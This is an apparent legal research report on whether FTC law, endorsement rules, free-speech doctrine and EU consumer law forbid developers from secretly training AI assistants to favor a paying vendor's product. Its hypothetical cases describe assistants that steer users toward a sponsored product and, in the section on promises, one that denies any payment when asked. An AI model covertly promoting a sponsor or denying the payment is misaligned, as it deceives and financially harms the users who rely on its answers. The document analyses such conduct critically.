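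The FTC has probably removed "The Luring Test" from its website. In March 2025 the agency, under new leadership, removed four years' worth of business blog posts, including guidance on AI, according to a *Wired* report quoted by Common Dreams. "The Luring Test" dates from May 2023, within that period. New York University's law school hosts a copy, but a company can't treat it as the agency's current advice.

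The removal has little legal effect, since a blog post by a staff attorney creates no duties. It also does not show that the FTC has lost interest in steering. In a policy statement proposed in 2026, the Commission called undisclosed steering of AI outputs away from users' expectations "likely to deceive", as quoted by Reed Smith.

### What binds a developer

| Source | Who issued it | Whom it binds |
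|---|---|---|
| Section 5 | Congress | Most businesses (banks answer to other regulators) |
| 1983 and 2015 policy statements | The commissioners | Nobody directly |
| 2002 and 2013 search letters | FTC staff | Nobody |
| LendEDU order, 2020 | The commissioners, by settlement | LendEDU and three of its executives |
| "The Luring Test", 2023 | A staff attorney | Nobody |

A developer does not break the law merely by ignoring the search letters. The FTC would have to prove deception under Section 5, and the letters would mainly be evidence of what people expect and what the industry had been told. Lawyers at BCLP call a policy statement the least binding of the FTC's tools.

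The deception test carries more weight than that suggests, because the FTC attached it to its decision in a contested case, *Cliffdale Associates*, and a federal appeals court later quoted that decision on what "material" means. The 2015 statement mostly applies the same test to formats. A court could reject how the FTC applied the test to a language model, but would be much less likely to reject the test itself.

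A settlement has more force than guidance, but it binds only those who sign it. The LendEDU order, which the FTC announced in 2020, carried a penalty of up to $43,280 per violation. Another company that sold its rankings would have been subject only to Section 5 of the FTC Act.

### Does there have to be an ad?

A developer's lawyer could make a respectable argument from the guidance that if the FTC wants training deals disclosed, it should write a rule that says so before it punishes anyone. For more than twenty years the FTC has told companies to distinguish advertising from natural results, and nearly all its advice on how to do so concerns labels, borders and placement. The 2015 statement is about "formatted" advertisements that come from a "sponsoring advertiser". In case A, the model produced the whole answer the same way it produces any other, with no text written by the vendor or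 inserted by the developer. A company that studied the guidance in good faith would not learn what to label.

The argument is strongest as a complaint about fair notice. As a reading of Section 5, it conflicts with the FTC's reasoning about search. The staff started from people's expectation that results would be ranked impartially. They then asked whether payment departed from that expectation and whether people would want to know. Only after that did they turn to labels, which were a convenient remedy on a results page. The earlier steps all apply to the shopkeeper's answer, even though labels do not.

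The FTC also warned in the 1960s that some ads might copy a news article so exactly that the caption "ADVERTISEMENT" would be meaningless and "incapable of curing the deception". It did not conclude that such an ad was lawful. By that logic, a developer can't make a promotion lawful by blending it into an answer so thoroughly that nobody can label it.

Engle's definition also eases the problem that a sponsored label on every mention of X would sometimes be wrong, because it covers a ranking based "in part" on payment. The trained weights produce every answer, including those that name Y or Z, so a notice that a vendor paid to influence how the assistant chooses accounting software would be true of all these answers.

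On balance, the broader reading is better, and LendEDU supports it because payment affected the whole ranking there too. But no court has ruled on the question for search engines or assistants. The FTC would also have to establish what users expect from a technology that most of them have used for only a few years.

### The five cases

Section 5 probably covers case A, in which the vendor paid and the developer trained the model to favor X. The answer implies that the assistant chose X on its merits and omits the payment. The hard element to prove is that consumers expect unpaid answers. For search engines, FTC staff could rely on an established industry practice of ranking by relevance. Assistants have a shorter history, but OpenAI and Google present their ads as separate, labeled items, which supports the same expectation. Evidence that many users suspect commercial influence would not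 be a sufficient defense, because the FTC counts a practice as deceptive if it misleads "a significant minority of reasonable consumers". Materiality should be easier to prove, given the presumption for fake independent reviews. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) also reports that many participants said the AI had affected their decisions.

The FTC judges what people expect by their experience of the medium. If paid preferences became common and widely known, a reasonable shopkeeper might stop expecting impartial answers, so the first developers to sell such preferences would be the easiest to sue.

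Case B, in which the vendor pays for or supplies training data, looks like paid inclusion. The training data correspond to the pool of pages a search engine draws on, and the developer has promised nothing about rank. Suppose the vendor of X supplies its manuals so that the assistant can explain how X handles sales tax. That resembles paying a search engine to crawl more of a website, and users may well benefit.

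The comparison is weaker for training data that recommend X. A search engine first collects pages and then ranks them with a separate formula, so a page can enter the pool without gaining an advantage in the ranking. A language model has no separate ranking step, so the examples that teach it about X also shift the probability that it will name X, as in the toy example. The 2002 letter calls for disclosure once inclusion distorts the ranking, and thousands of bookkeeping answers that use X in their worked examples could easily distort a model's recommendations in the same way. A sensible dividing line would be whether the vendor's data measurably raised X's share of recommendations, whatever the contract called the payment.

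The developer in case B might say that it took free data and no money. That seems a weak defense, since good training data are expensive and the FTC wrote "payment or other consideration" in its footnote on television. A developer that did not know the data favored X is in a better position. Lack of intent is no defense to deception, but the FTC could not presume materiality on the ground that the developer knew what users needed to be told.

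In case C the developer sells X itself. Engle's cover note doesn't apply, because it concerned payment by a third party. The outcome depends on what the shopkeeper knows. If the assistant and the accounting program carry the same brand, a reasonable person would expect some favoritism, much as a reader recognizes an obvious car ad in a news feed. If the brands differ, the case resembles the FTC's case against NourishLife, which sold children's dietary supplements. The FTC alleged that the sellers ran a website presented as an independent scientific resource without disclosing their relationship to it. So the FTC can pursue a company for disguising self-promotion as neutral advice, even when no outside vendor pays.

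These disclosure rules don't cover Case D, because nobody paid for the recommendations. A model's tendency to name famous brands is not in itself a deceptive practice. The developer could still be accused of deception if it advertised the model's recommendations as unbiased after its own tests had shown a strong lean toward X.

In case E, a bank licensed the leaning model without knowing it. If the lean came from a paid deal, the bank's customers are misled just as much as the shopkeeper in case A, but the bank could not have disclosed a payment it didn't know about. The FTC staff dealt with a similar arrangement in the 2002 letter. They encouraged search engines that supplied results to other websites to discuss with those sites whether any paid results met the guidance. They also directed the letter's advice to "meta" search engines, which display results gathered from other engines. So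 the staff expected both the supplier and the company facing the public to consider disclosure. The FTC could go after the developer, but its power under Section 5 doesn't extend to banks, so a banking regulator would have to deal with the bank.

### Why a promise makes the case easier

Much of the difficulty in case A comes from having to prove an implied claim. Most of that difficulty goes away if a developer has publicly promised that nobody can pay to influence its answers and then sells a preference, because the FTC can compare the promise with the contract. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and the charge would closely follow the one against LendEDU.

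OpenAI's statement that ads "do not influence the answers" is a promise of this kind. A company that made such a promise might argue that a trained-in preference is not an ad. That argument would be hard to sustain under Engle's definition, which treats ranking based on payment as a form of advertising. The company could also argue that few users had read the promise. The FTC would answer that the company had published it to win people's trust, and that news outlets had repeated it.

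The promise may even appear in the assistant's answers, as it did in the 2024 experiment. If the shopkeeper in case A asks about payment and the assistant denies it, the developer's product has made an express false statement about the fact in dispute, and an investigator could obtain that statement by typing one question.

A developer that has promised nothing is harder to pursue, so a cautious one might stay silent. Adding a line about "commercial partnerships" to its terms of service would do little good, since the FTC has held for decades that fine print may not be enough to correct a misleading impression, and that telling the buyer the truth later may not be enough to cure a deceptive first contact. In a 1970s case, encyclopedia salesmen got into people's homes by posing as survey-takers, and the FTC ordered them to present a card stating the purpose of the visit before they went in.

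## Is an assistant's recommendation an endorsement?

When a racing driver praises a tire in a commercial, viewers give the praise some weight because they assume the driver believes it. The FTC has guidance on endorsements like this, separate from its guidance on search results. The endorsement guidance may fit the assistant's answer to the shopkeeper better, because it doesn't depend on finding an ad on a page.

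The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), called the Endorsement Guides, explain how the agency applies Section 5 to endorsements. FTC staff say that the Guides don't have the force of law, but that a company whose practices are inconsistent with them may face a Section 5 case. If the company had already received a formal notice about deceptive endorsements, the FTC could also seek civil penalties.

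The Guides define an endorsement as a promotional message for a product that consumers are likely to take as the view of someone other than the advertiser. Each part of that definition raises a different question about an assistant.

### A promotional message

The shopkeeper's answer doesn't have to sound like a sales pitch. In the FTC's examples, the seller's involvement usually decides whether praise is promotional.

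| FTC example | Endorsement? | Closest situation with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A customer buys dog food and praises it online | No | Case D, where nobody paid |
| The manufacturer features a customer's review on its homepage | Yes | The vendor of X quotes the assistant in an ad |
| A customer gets a free trial bag, with no request for a review, and praises it | No | The vendor supplies its manuals and expects nothing |
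| A customer joins a program that gives out free products in return for reviews | Yes | Case A, and case B if the data recommend X |
| An unfamiliar announcer praises a drug on the manufacturer's behalf | No | Case C, if the assistant and X share a brand |

In case B, the developer would point out that it promised the vendor nothing about rank, but that may not help much. In another example, a manufacturer sends a year's worth of dog food coupons to the owner of a dog with a large social media following and asks the owner to feature the brand in the dog's feed. The resulting posts are endorsements even though the owner could have declined.

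The FTC treats the dog food review from the free-product program as an endorsement because of the reviewer's connection to the manufacturer, even if the reviewer would have loved the food anyway. So an investigator applying the Guides wouldn't need to work out which recommendations of X the training had caused.

The Guides' definition of an endorsement does not cover everything a vendor might buy. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) lists several ways to build commercial influence into an assistant's answers, including mentioning rivals' drawbacks while leaving out the same drawbacks in the favored product. Under the Guides, a paid negative statement about a competitor is not an endorsement, although it can still violate Section 5. This gap could matter because, in the eBook experiment, criticism of the alternatives predicted a sponsored choice better than praise did.

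### Opinions that a model may not have

The message must also be one that "consumers are likely to believe reflects the opinions, beliefs, findings, or experiences" of the endorser. This test depends on what consumers believe, even if a language model has no opinions or experiences. In one FTC example, an actor reading from a script says that a home fitness machine is the best the actor has ever tried. The statement is an endorsement because viewers are likely to think the actor means it. It would not be an endorsement if the actor only explained how the machine works and what it costs.

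Some evidence suggests that people attribute judgment to assistants. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) cites research in which users saw the output of generative AI as objective or data-driven, which is close in meaning to "findings". Atleson's FTC post warned that people may trust chatbots more when they use personal pronouns. The recommendation "For a small shop I would choose X" uses such a pronoun and sounds like the result of a comparison.

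A model's lack of opinions does matter for another rule in the Guides, which requires an endorsement to reflect the endorser's honest opinions, findings, beliefs or experience. Lawyers have applied this rule to virtual influencers, the computer-generated characters that promote products on social media. InfoLawGroup's *Virtual Influencers Are Now Officially Regulated Endorsers* argues that these characters can't have personal experience with a product, so they can't form opinions based on experience. National Law Review's *FTC Disclosures Still a Focus in Interactive Media* (2026) advises that a virtual influencer should not say "I love this coffee!" The objection that a model has no opinions could therefore hurt the developer, because it suggests that some of the assistant's promotional statements can't be honest. An assistant could still truthfully report findings, such as that X costs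 less than Y.

### The model or the company?

In 2023, the FTC added that an endorser "could be or appear to be an individual, group, or institution", which makes it easier to treat an assistant as an endorser. In the notice adopting the revision, the FTC (2023) rejected a suggestion that the phrase covered only virtual influencers. It also meant to include writers of fake reviews and organizations that don't exist.

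According to Chambers' *Advertising and Marketing 2025* (2025), a guide for practicing lawyers, the revision covers AI-generated personas in general, and advertisers must disclose when a brand pays or controls one. Like the two law-firm articles, the guide discusses characters that a brand uses to promote its products, not an assistant that answers a shopkeeper's question. Culp and colleagues address a more similar case, advising companies to disclose any sponsorship or endorsement that could influence the credibility of a chatbot's output.

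It seems simpler to treat the developer, rather than the assistant, as the endorser. An assistant that has a name and uses "I" might well appear to be an individual, but nobody can pay or sue a model, so the duty to disclose would have to fall on the company behind it. One of the FTC's examples supports this approach. In it, a company runs a website that ranks wireless headphones and accepts money from manufacturers for higher positions. When a commenter asked what this had to do with endorsements, the FTC replied that the website endorses the products it reviews. By the same reasoning, a developer whose assistant recommends accounting software endorses that software, whatever users think the model is.

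In case E, the shopkeeper may think the recommendation comes from the bank. The bank would then appear to be the endorser, but only the developer has a connection to the vendor. The FTC's examples don't directly cover that arrangement.

The Guides have stricter rules for experts and organizations. An expert must have examined the product as thoroughly as others with that expertise normally would, and must have compared it with rivals if the endorsement implies a comparison. For example, the president of a cleaning service who praises a cleanser on television can rely on the company's experience, but only because the president doesn't claim to have "chosen" or "selected" it in a side-by-side test. An assistant that says "I would choose X" may well imply such a test. An organization's endorsement must come from a process that fairly reflects its collective judgment, and a sales contract is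 not such a process. So a developer that promoted its assistant as an expert on business software could violate these rules even if it disclosed the payment.

### When the developer sells the product

An endorser must be "a party other than the sponsoring advertiser". In case C, the developer sells X itself, so formally there is no other party. If X and the assistant share a brand, the assistant is like the drug company's announcer, who speaks for the advertiser.

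If the assistant and the vendor have different brands, the definition of an endorsement may still apply because it depends on what consumers believe. In another FTC example, a trampoline manufacturer runs a review site that appears to belong to an independent trampoline institute. The FTC calls the site deceptive and includes it among endorsements by organizations, even though the institute and the manufacturer are the same company.

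The FTC's binding *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) addresses this situation more directly. It prohibits a business from materially misrepresenting that a website, organization or entity it controls provides independent reviews or opinions about a category that includes its own products. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), a staff template for companies suspected of violations, mentions penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

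The FTC explains that "independent" means only that the opinions don't come from a business that sells any of the products under review. In case C, a developer that sells X isn't independent, so the dispute would be over whether the assistant had implied that it was. A trade association asked the FTC to limit the provision to websites whose core service is reviews, and the FTC refused, so a general-purpose assistant gets no exemption for also writing emails and recipes. The developer could still argue that an assistant is a product rather than a "website, organization, or entity", but that argument seems weak when people use the assistant through the developer's website.

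The rule probably fills the gap in case C when the brands differ. It does little for case A, where the developer sells no accounting software, so its opinions count as independent in this narrow sense even though a vendor paid to change them.

The rule's ban on buying positive reviews sounds closer to case A, but it covers only evaluations by actual or purported consumers on sites that publish such reviews. According to Alston & Bird (2024), the FTC has said the rule covers AI-generated reviews. But the FTC was concerned about fake reviews that appear to be written by customers, and the shopkeeper knows the assistant isn't one.

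### What the developer would have to disclose

If the recommendation is an endorsement, the Guides may require disclosure of a material connection, which is a tie between endorser and seller that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The endorser must disclose the tie if a significant minority of the audience doesn't understand or expect it. For example, viewers expect a film star in a food commercial to be earning money from it, but they don't expect a doctor in a commercial for an anti-snoring product to receive a percentage of sales. The FTC acknowledges that finding out what an audience expects may require empirical testing.

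A paper company can pay an association a reasonable fee to evaluate its paper and then display the association's seal, because consumers expect companies to pay for certification. A developer could probably charge every accounting software vendor a similar fee for testing, as long as the fee didn't affect the results.

The disclosure must describe the connection well enough for people to judge its significance, but it doesn't need to include every detail of the deal. In one FTC example, a reviewer mentions receiving a 99-cent app for free but not the $50 that came with it, which the FTC considers inadequate. A case B developer that credited the vendor for its manuals but didn't mention that the vendor also paid it would have the same problem.

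The disclosure must also be "clear and conspicuous", which means hard to miss and easy to understand. In an interactive medium, it should be unavoidable. An influencer can't put the disclosure only on a profile page, so a developer presumably couldn't put it only on a help page. A voice assistant would have to say it aloud. Nothing else in the communication should contradict the disclosure, so a label wouldn't be enough if the assistant then told the shopkeeper that nobody had paid.

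For case A, even a perfect disclosure may not be enough. The FTC says the headphone site's paid rankings are deceptive whether or not the site claims to be objective, and that disclosing the payments would be inadequate because the payments "actually determine the headphones' relative rankings". This goes further than the LendEDU case, in which the company had expressly promised objectivity. If the site earned only commissions from links and didn't sell positions, disclosure would be enough.

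A developer could reply that its training only influences the answer, since the toy model still recommends Y or Z in 31% of cases. The Guides make a similar distinction for customer reviews. A manufacturer can pay for reviews if it discloses the payment and lets customers write what they like, but a disclosure isn't enough if it pays only for positive reviews. Training that rewards the model for naming X looks more like paying only for positive reviews.

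This is hard to reconcile with the search letters, which let companies sell placement as long as they clearly disclose the payment. The difference may be that a labeled search ad can leave the unpaid ranking intact, whereas the headphone manufacturers' payments change the ranking itself. A paid preference likewise changes the assistant's recommendations themselves.

### Who is responsible

In case A, the vendor would be the advertiser and the developer the endorser. The FTC can hold an advertiser liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not liable. It expects advertisers to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations. The vendor can't read a shopkeeper's private chat with the assistant the way it can read an influencer's posts, so it would have to monitor the assistant by asking it questions.

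The developer could be liable for statements it knew or should have known were deceptive, and for failing to disclose the connection. Ad agencies, review brokers and similar intermediaries can also be liable for their part, which would probably include a broker that arranged the training deal. The FTC does not intend this liability to cover companies that merely provide production services without developing the content or knowing whether it is accurate. A contractor that only formatted the training examples would probably not be liable, but one that wrote them would be at greater risk.

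### Do the Guides really apply?

As with the search guidance, a developer could argue that the FTC wrote the Guides for identifiable messages, such as a commercial, a post or a seal on a package. The vendor in case A bought only a change in probabilities across a huge number of private answers that nobody at either company wrote. Camargo describes a similar practice, "Probability Placement", in which a company adjusts the model's probabilities while it is answering rather than through training, and notes that this practice need not produce a separate advertisement. The developer could add that users know they are talking to a company's software and may treat it as that company's spokesperson.

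The headphone site is a good answer to most of this. The FTC treats its rankings as an endorsement because they express the operator's own apparent judgment, which the payments have changed, even though the manufacturers don't write them and no row of the table is an ad. The spokesperson comparison also fails in case A, because the announcer in the drug commercial openly speaks for the company that sells the drug, while the shopkeeper has no reason to think that the assistant speaks for the vendor of X.

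Unlike the headphone site, which publishes one ranking for everyone, the assistant writes a new answer each time. That makes the payment's effect harder to prove, but it hardly changes what a shopkeeper would believe on reading the answer.

The developer has a stronger argument about the Guides' legal status because the FTC would still have to prove a violation of Section 5, as it acknowledges. The policy statement on undisclosed steering that the FTC proposed in 2026 would at least avoid the question of who the endorser is.

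## Is hidden steering deceptive in itself, and does free speech law protect it?

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy on companies that secretly steer their AI systems' answers. The FTC considers such steering probably deceptive, whatever the company's reason. This theory doesn't require a separate ad or an endorser, so it might fit the shopkeeper's answer better than the older guidance does.

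In December 2025, President Trump ordered the FTC to address state laws that make companies alter their models' "truthful outputs". When the FTC announced its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), Chairman Andrew Ferguson asked to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". The FTC did not write the statement with advertising in mind. The statement drew free speech objections under the First Amendment, and a developer that took payment to favor a vendor could raise the same objections in its defense.

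### The FTC's argument

AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. The FTC infers from this marketing a promise that the systems "aim to produce the best output possible given technological and resource constraints", in the words of the draft quoted in *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026).

Users rely on that promise, according to the FTC, which cites a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. People who ask a question therefore expect the system to pursue their goal, and a developer that trains it toward a different goal without telling them is likely to mislead them. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* gives the main example, a model secretly trained to correct supposed "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. Such steering is material,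 in the FTC's view, because users may pay for a product that doesn't work as advertised and rely on answers that are "worse by design", as Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* puts it.

A developer can avoid liability by disclosing the system's other goal clearly and repeatedly enough to change what users expect. The further the system departs from what people would assume, the more prominent the disclosure would have to be.

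The FTC treats technical errors differently from hidden steering. A model that invents a tax deadline because of its technical limits does not violate Section 5 for that reason alone. The FTC also accepts that systems balance accuracy against goals such as brevity, and that users sometimes ask for fiction.

The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, which BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) calls a "curious step" for a policy statement. The comment period closed on July 31, and the FTC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the statement since.

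Adopting the policy statement would not make it law. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission issued a policy statement on internet access, and three years later it tried to enforce those principles through an order against Comcast for interfering with file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF cite this case as a warning to the FTC in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026). The FTC is in a better position because it can sue directly under Section 5, but a court would decide independently what Section 5 means.

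### Does the argument extend to a sponsor's money?

The FTC's examples concern ideology, public pressure and state law, but it adds that a company's motives don't matter, whether it is "motivated by profit, shaping public opinion, or anything else". Case A, in which the vendor of X pays for the training, easily fits that description. The shopkeeper wants software that suits a small shop, but the developer has given the model a second goal and nobody tells the shopkeeper.

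The remark about motive is one of the less controversial parts of the draft, and *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (Sayyed, 2026) calls the principle well settled. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, objects that the agency applies it selectively. An undisclosed safety refusal also steers users away from what they asked for, yet the FTC exempts some refusals and condemns training for "equity". Sayyed wants the FTC to apply one principle to all hidden aims and act only if it has evidence of a specific consumer expectation and the departure from it was material. A paid preference would probably be an easier case under that principle than an ideological one, because the FTC has dealt with hidden payments for decades.

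Steering isn't deceptive in itself. Sayyed points out that liability comes from a mismatch between what a company represents and what its system does, not from the design choice. If the developer in case A told every shopkeeper about the deal, the same model would give the same answers, but the payment would no longer be hidden.

Section 5 also bans unfair practices, and the FTC took no position on that ban in the draft. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Sayyed doubts that a political answer that a user dislikes causes substantial injury. But a shopkeeper who buys worse or more expensive software loses money and can hardly avoid a preference that nobody has disclosed. Under the unfairness ban, the FTC would not need to prove an implied promise, but it would have to prove the loss, which could be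 difficult if X is a decent program.

### No neutral model, and little evidence

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF object that no model has an unaltered state that steering could change. To make a model useful, developers have to decide which answers to reward. The groups think "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a chatbot's behavior as a whole, just as it has none for a search engine's algorithm. The word does have a clear meaning for a system that makes medical diagnoses, because researchers can compare its output with known correct answers. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) also says the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems.

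This objection weakens the FTC's general theory more than it weakens a case about payment. Proving that a vendor paid to change this model does not require a neutral model for comparison. Without the deal, the developer might still have released a model that leaned toward Y, but the developer would not have been concealing a sale.

The implied promise can also be challenged, since the FTC derives a single promise for a whole industry from different companies' slogans. Sayyed classes phrases such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary buyers don't take seriously. Szóka and colleagues note that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* promised the "sum of human knowledge" in 1910. They also cite FTC chairman Timothy Muris, who declined in 2004 to act on a complaint about Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the agency would have had to evaluate the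 news itself. They conclude that the FTC can't police claims of objectivity without deciding what is objective.

That conclusion seems too broad. In the LendEDU case, the FTC could test a claim of objectivity by looking at what lenders had paid, without deciding which loan was best. In case A, the FTC would read the contract between the vendor and the developer, and would not need expertise in accounting software.

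The critics have a stronger case about what users expect. The 90% figure comes from a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked important facts and claims in their conversations with Claude. Szóka and colleagues suggest that the others may simply be busy or lazy. Sayyed adds that relying on an answer is no evidence of what people believe the developer trained the model to do. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF note that the FTC cites no survey or complaint data, although it requires companies to substantiate their own claims.

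A survey for case A could be much narrower. Researchers could show shopkeepers the answer recommending X and ask whether they think X's vendor paid for the recommendation. The existing experiments don't quite settle that question.

Szóka and colleagues also argue that consumers can protect themselves by asking several assistants the same question. This might expose a political slant, but if one assistant recommends X to a shopkeeper and two others recommend Y, the shopkeeper learns only that they disagree, not whether any of them was trained to favor a vendor.

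### When is a recommendation commercial speech?

Szóka and colleagues, whose think tank rejects most of the draft, concede that when a user asks for product advice and the answer rests on a hidden financial interest, "such surreptitious advertising may, of course, be deceptive". They compare it to an undisclosed paid search result.

The concession depends on the difference between commercial and other speech. The Supreme Court has described commercial speech as speech that does "no more than propose a commercial transaction". The First Amendment protects it less than other speech, and doesn't protect it at all if it is misleading. Most of what an assistant writes, such as answers about history or sales tax, is not commercial, and the government has far less power to punish it for being slanted or wrong.

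The Court considered how to tell the two apart in *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), a case about a contraceptive maker that wanted to mail informational pamphlets. The company conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements. They also referred to a specific product, and the company had an economic motive for mailing them. The Court held that these three facts together made the pamphlets commercial speech, though no single one would have been enough.

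In case A, the answer names a specific product, and the vendor's payment gives the developer an economic motive. The developer would dispute that the answer is an advertisement, a point the company in *Bolger* conceded. The FTC could cite its search guidance, which treats a ranking based on payment as advertising. That guidance doesn't bind a court, but under *Bolger*, speech can be an advertisement even if the advertiser doesn't call it one.

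The developer's motive makes no difference to whether the shopkeeper was misled, but it may determine whether the FTC can act at all. Szóka and colleagues criticize the FTC for overlooking this, and call an economic motive necessary for speech to count as commercial. But the passage they quote from *Bolger* establishes only that such a motive isn't sufficient. On either reading, the payment helps the FTC's case. If a developer secretly trained its assistant to favor accounting programs from worker-owned companies purely out of conviction, the shopkeeper might be misled just as badly, but the FTC would struggle to show that the recommendation was commercial speech.

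*FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), a case about a diabetes book, suggests how a court might see the difference. As Szóka and colleagues describe it, a federal court declined to assess whether science supported the book's medical advice, because the publisher had no commercial interest in what the book recommended. The FTC could still challenge the book's advertising, which said that science had proven the method could reverse diabetes in 28 days. An AI developer with no stake in accounting software is in a similar position to the book's publisher. In case A the developer does have a stake, so the court's reason for not assessing the advice doesn't apply.

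The developer might reply that the paid part can't be separated from the rest. One answer may explain sales tax, compare invoicing features and recommend X, and a disclosure rule faces a stricter test if it burdens fully protected speech that is "inextricably intertwined" with commercial speech. This argument is serious when the preference is spread through a model's weights. But the pamphlets in *Bolger* were informational too, and the Court still treated them as commercial speech. Here, the developer chose to blend the promotion into the advice.

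### Does a developer have an editor's freedom?

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court discussed a Texas law meant to correct what the state saw as social media platforms' bias against conservatives. The Court said platforms engage in expression when they choose which posts to display and how. It also said it is not the government's job to "un-bias" private speech.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF think the choices developers make in training deserve the same protection. The Supreme Court has not decided whether they do. In a separate opinion that Sayyed cites, Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform relies on a language model to decide which posts to remove.

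If courts extend *Moody* to training, a developer could favor X because it admires X, or for no reason at all, but it would not necessarily be free to sell that choice and hide the sale. In a 1945 case against the Associated Press, the Court said that publishers must obey the laws on business practices like everyone else, and Szóka and colleagues accept that the FTC can regulate deception in business practices. Texas also wanted to change which posts people saw in *Moody*, whereas a rule that only requires the developer to disclose the payment would leave its recommendation of X unchanged.

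The FTC's position on paid headphone rankings implies that it could forbid paid preferences even when the developer discloses them. The FTC would have more trouble defending such a ban, because the recommendation may no longer mislead shopkeepers once they understand that the vendor paid. The government would then have to show that the ban directly serves a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The FTC could cite the eBook experiment, in which most people chose a sponsored book despite a label and a warning, but a court might tell it to try a better label first.

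### What can the government make a developer say?

A disclosure rule raises its own free speech problem because it forces a company to speak. The leading case is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let the state require that disclosure. Under *Zauderer*, the government can generally make advertisers disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they offer. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Court refused to extend this rule to notices about abortion, which it considered a controversial subject.

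Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF apply the distinction to AI by separating rules that make a company disclose facts from rules that make it profess beliefs. They read the FTC's draft as requiring a company to announce that it has put ideology ahead of accuracy, and they compare this to a loyalty oath. They are more open to rules about facts, such as the source of the training data or the instructions in the system prompt.

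A notice reading "The vendor of X paid us to train this assistant to recommend X" is factual, and a developer that signed the contract can't seriously dispute it. A notice that the assistant is "not designed to give the best answer" is closer to a confession, and the developer may sincerely believe that X is the best program for a small shop. The FTC's draft leans toward the second kind of notice, since the agency wants companies to dispel the idea that a system is designed to give "the best answer possible". The agency doesn't need to go that far when the preference is a paid one.

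The three groups think that a rule requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive in court, partly because companies would only have to publish text that already exists. Such a rule would miss case A, where the prompt never mentions X. But the same reasoning applies equally to a rule requiring companies to publish the sales contract, which also already exists.

A notice that the payment had raised X's share of recommendations from 20% to 69% would give the shopkeeper more information. But it would be harder to defend under *Zauderer*, because the numbers depend on which questions the developer tested and which model it used for comparison. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF similarly consider benchmark scores too unreliable to mandate yet.

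### When no outside vendor pays

In case C, the developer sells X itself. Its assistant's praise for X is a seller's speech about its own product, so a court should more readily call it commercial than in case A. The Constitution does not stop a company from promoting its own goods. Where separate brands hide the connection, the necessary disclosure is "We make X", which is plainly factual and uncontroversial.

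Case D, in which the model's lean toward X arose from ordinary training, falls outside the FTC's theory because nobody deliberately steered the model toward X. It also has the strongest claim to constitutional protection. The answer names a product, but the developer doesn't benefit from sales of X. The developer does earn money from subscriptions, but so do newspapers, and that doesn't make their restaurant reviews commercial speech. A government order to correct the lean would be much like what the Court told Texas it could not do. A compulsory warning that the model "favors big brands" would also be doubtful. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF quote legal scholars who consider assessments of bias harder to compel than a list of training sources.

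A developer could also discover that its model favors X and leave it that way, hoping to sell advertising to X's vendor later. The developer would then have an economic motive, even though nobody had paid it and it hadn't deliberately trained the model to favor X. The FTC aims its draft at deliberate design choices, and it is unclear whether deciding not to retrain a model would count as one.

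## Does EU law forbid an undisclosed paid preference?

The European Union has legislated much of what the FTC left to guidance. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), or UCPD, prohibits unfair business practices toward consumers. Since May 2022, its list of practices that are always unfair has included taking undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results. A directive takes effect through national laws, so a Dutch court would apply the Dutch version. The versions differ little, because member states generally can't be stricter or more lenient than the directive, except in a few fields such as financial services.

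### The shopkeeper is not a consumer

The current *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (UCPD) wouldn't protect the shopkeeper, because it defines a consumer as a person acting for purposes "outside his trade, business, craft or profession", and someone who buys accounting software for a shop is acting for business purposes. The FTC, by contrast, can protect small businesses under Section 5.

Business customers must rely on a separate EU directive on misleading advertising. It prohibits advertising that deceives the people it reaches and is likely to affect what they buy, and it defines advertising broadly enough to include an answer designed to promote X. But it has no list of banned practices and no specific rule about hidden payment. Member states may add protection, so the shopkeeper's protection depends a good deal on the country. Germany's unfair competition act, for example, applies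 the duty to reveal commercial intent to business customers as well as consumers.

Suppose instead that the shopkeeper asks the same assistant for an app to manage the family's budget. The vendor of X also sells a budgeting app, and its payment to the developer covered this question too. The assistant answers, "For a household budget I would choose X." The shopkeeper is now acting as a consumer, so the UCPD applies.

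### The blacklist and the general ban

A regulator can challenge a practice under the UCPD by showing either that it is likely to mislead the average consumer into a decision they would not otherwise have made, or that it is on the blacklist in the directive's first annex. Nobody has to assess a blacklisted practice's effect on consumers.

| Provision | What it targets | Must the regulator show a likely effect on decisions? |
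|---|---|---|
| Annex I, point 11 | Paid promotion in editorial content, with no clear notice | No |
| Annex I, point 11a | Undisclosed payment for a higher rank in search results | No |
| Annex I, point 22 | A business that poses as a non-business or as a consumer | No |
| Article 7(2) | Hidden commercial intent | Yes |
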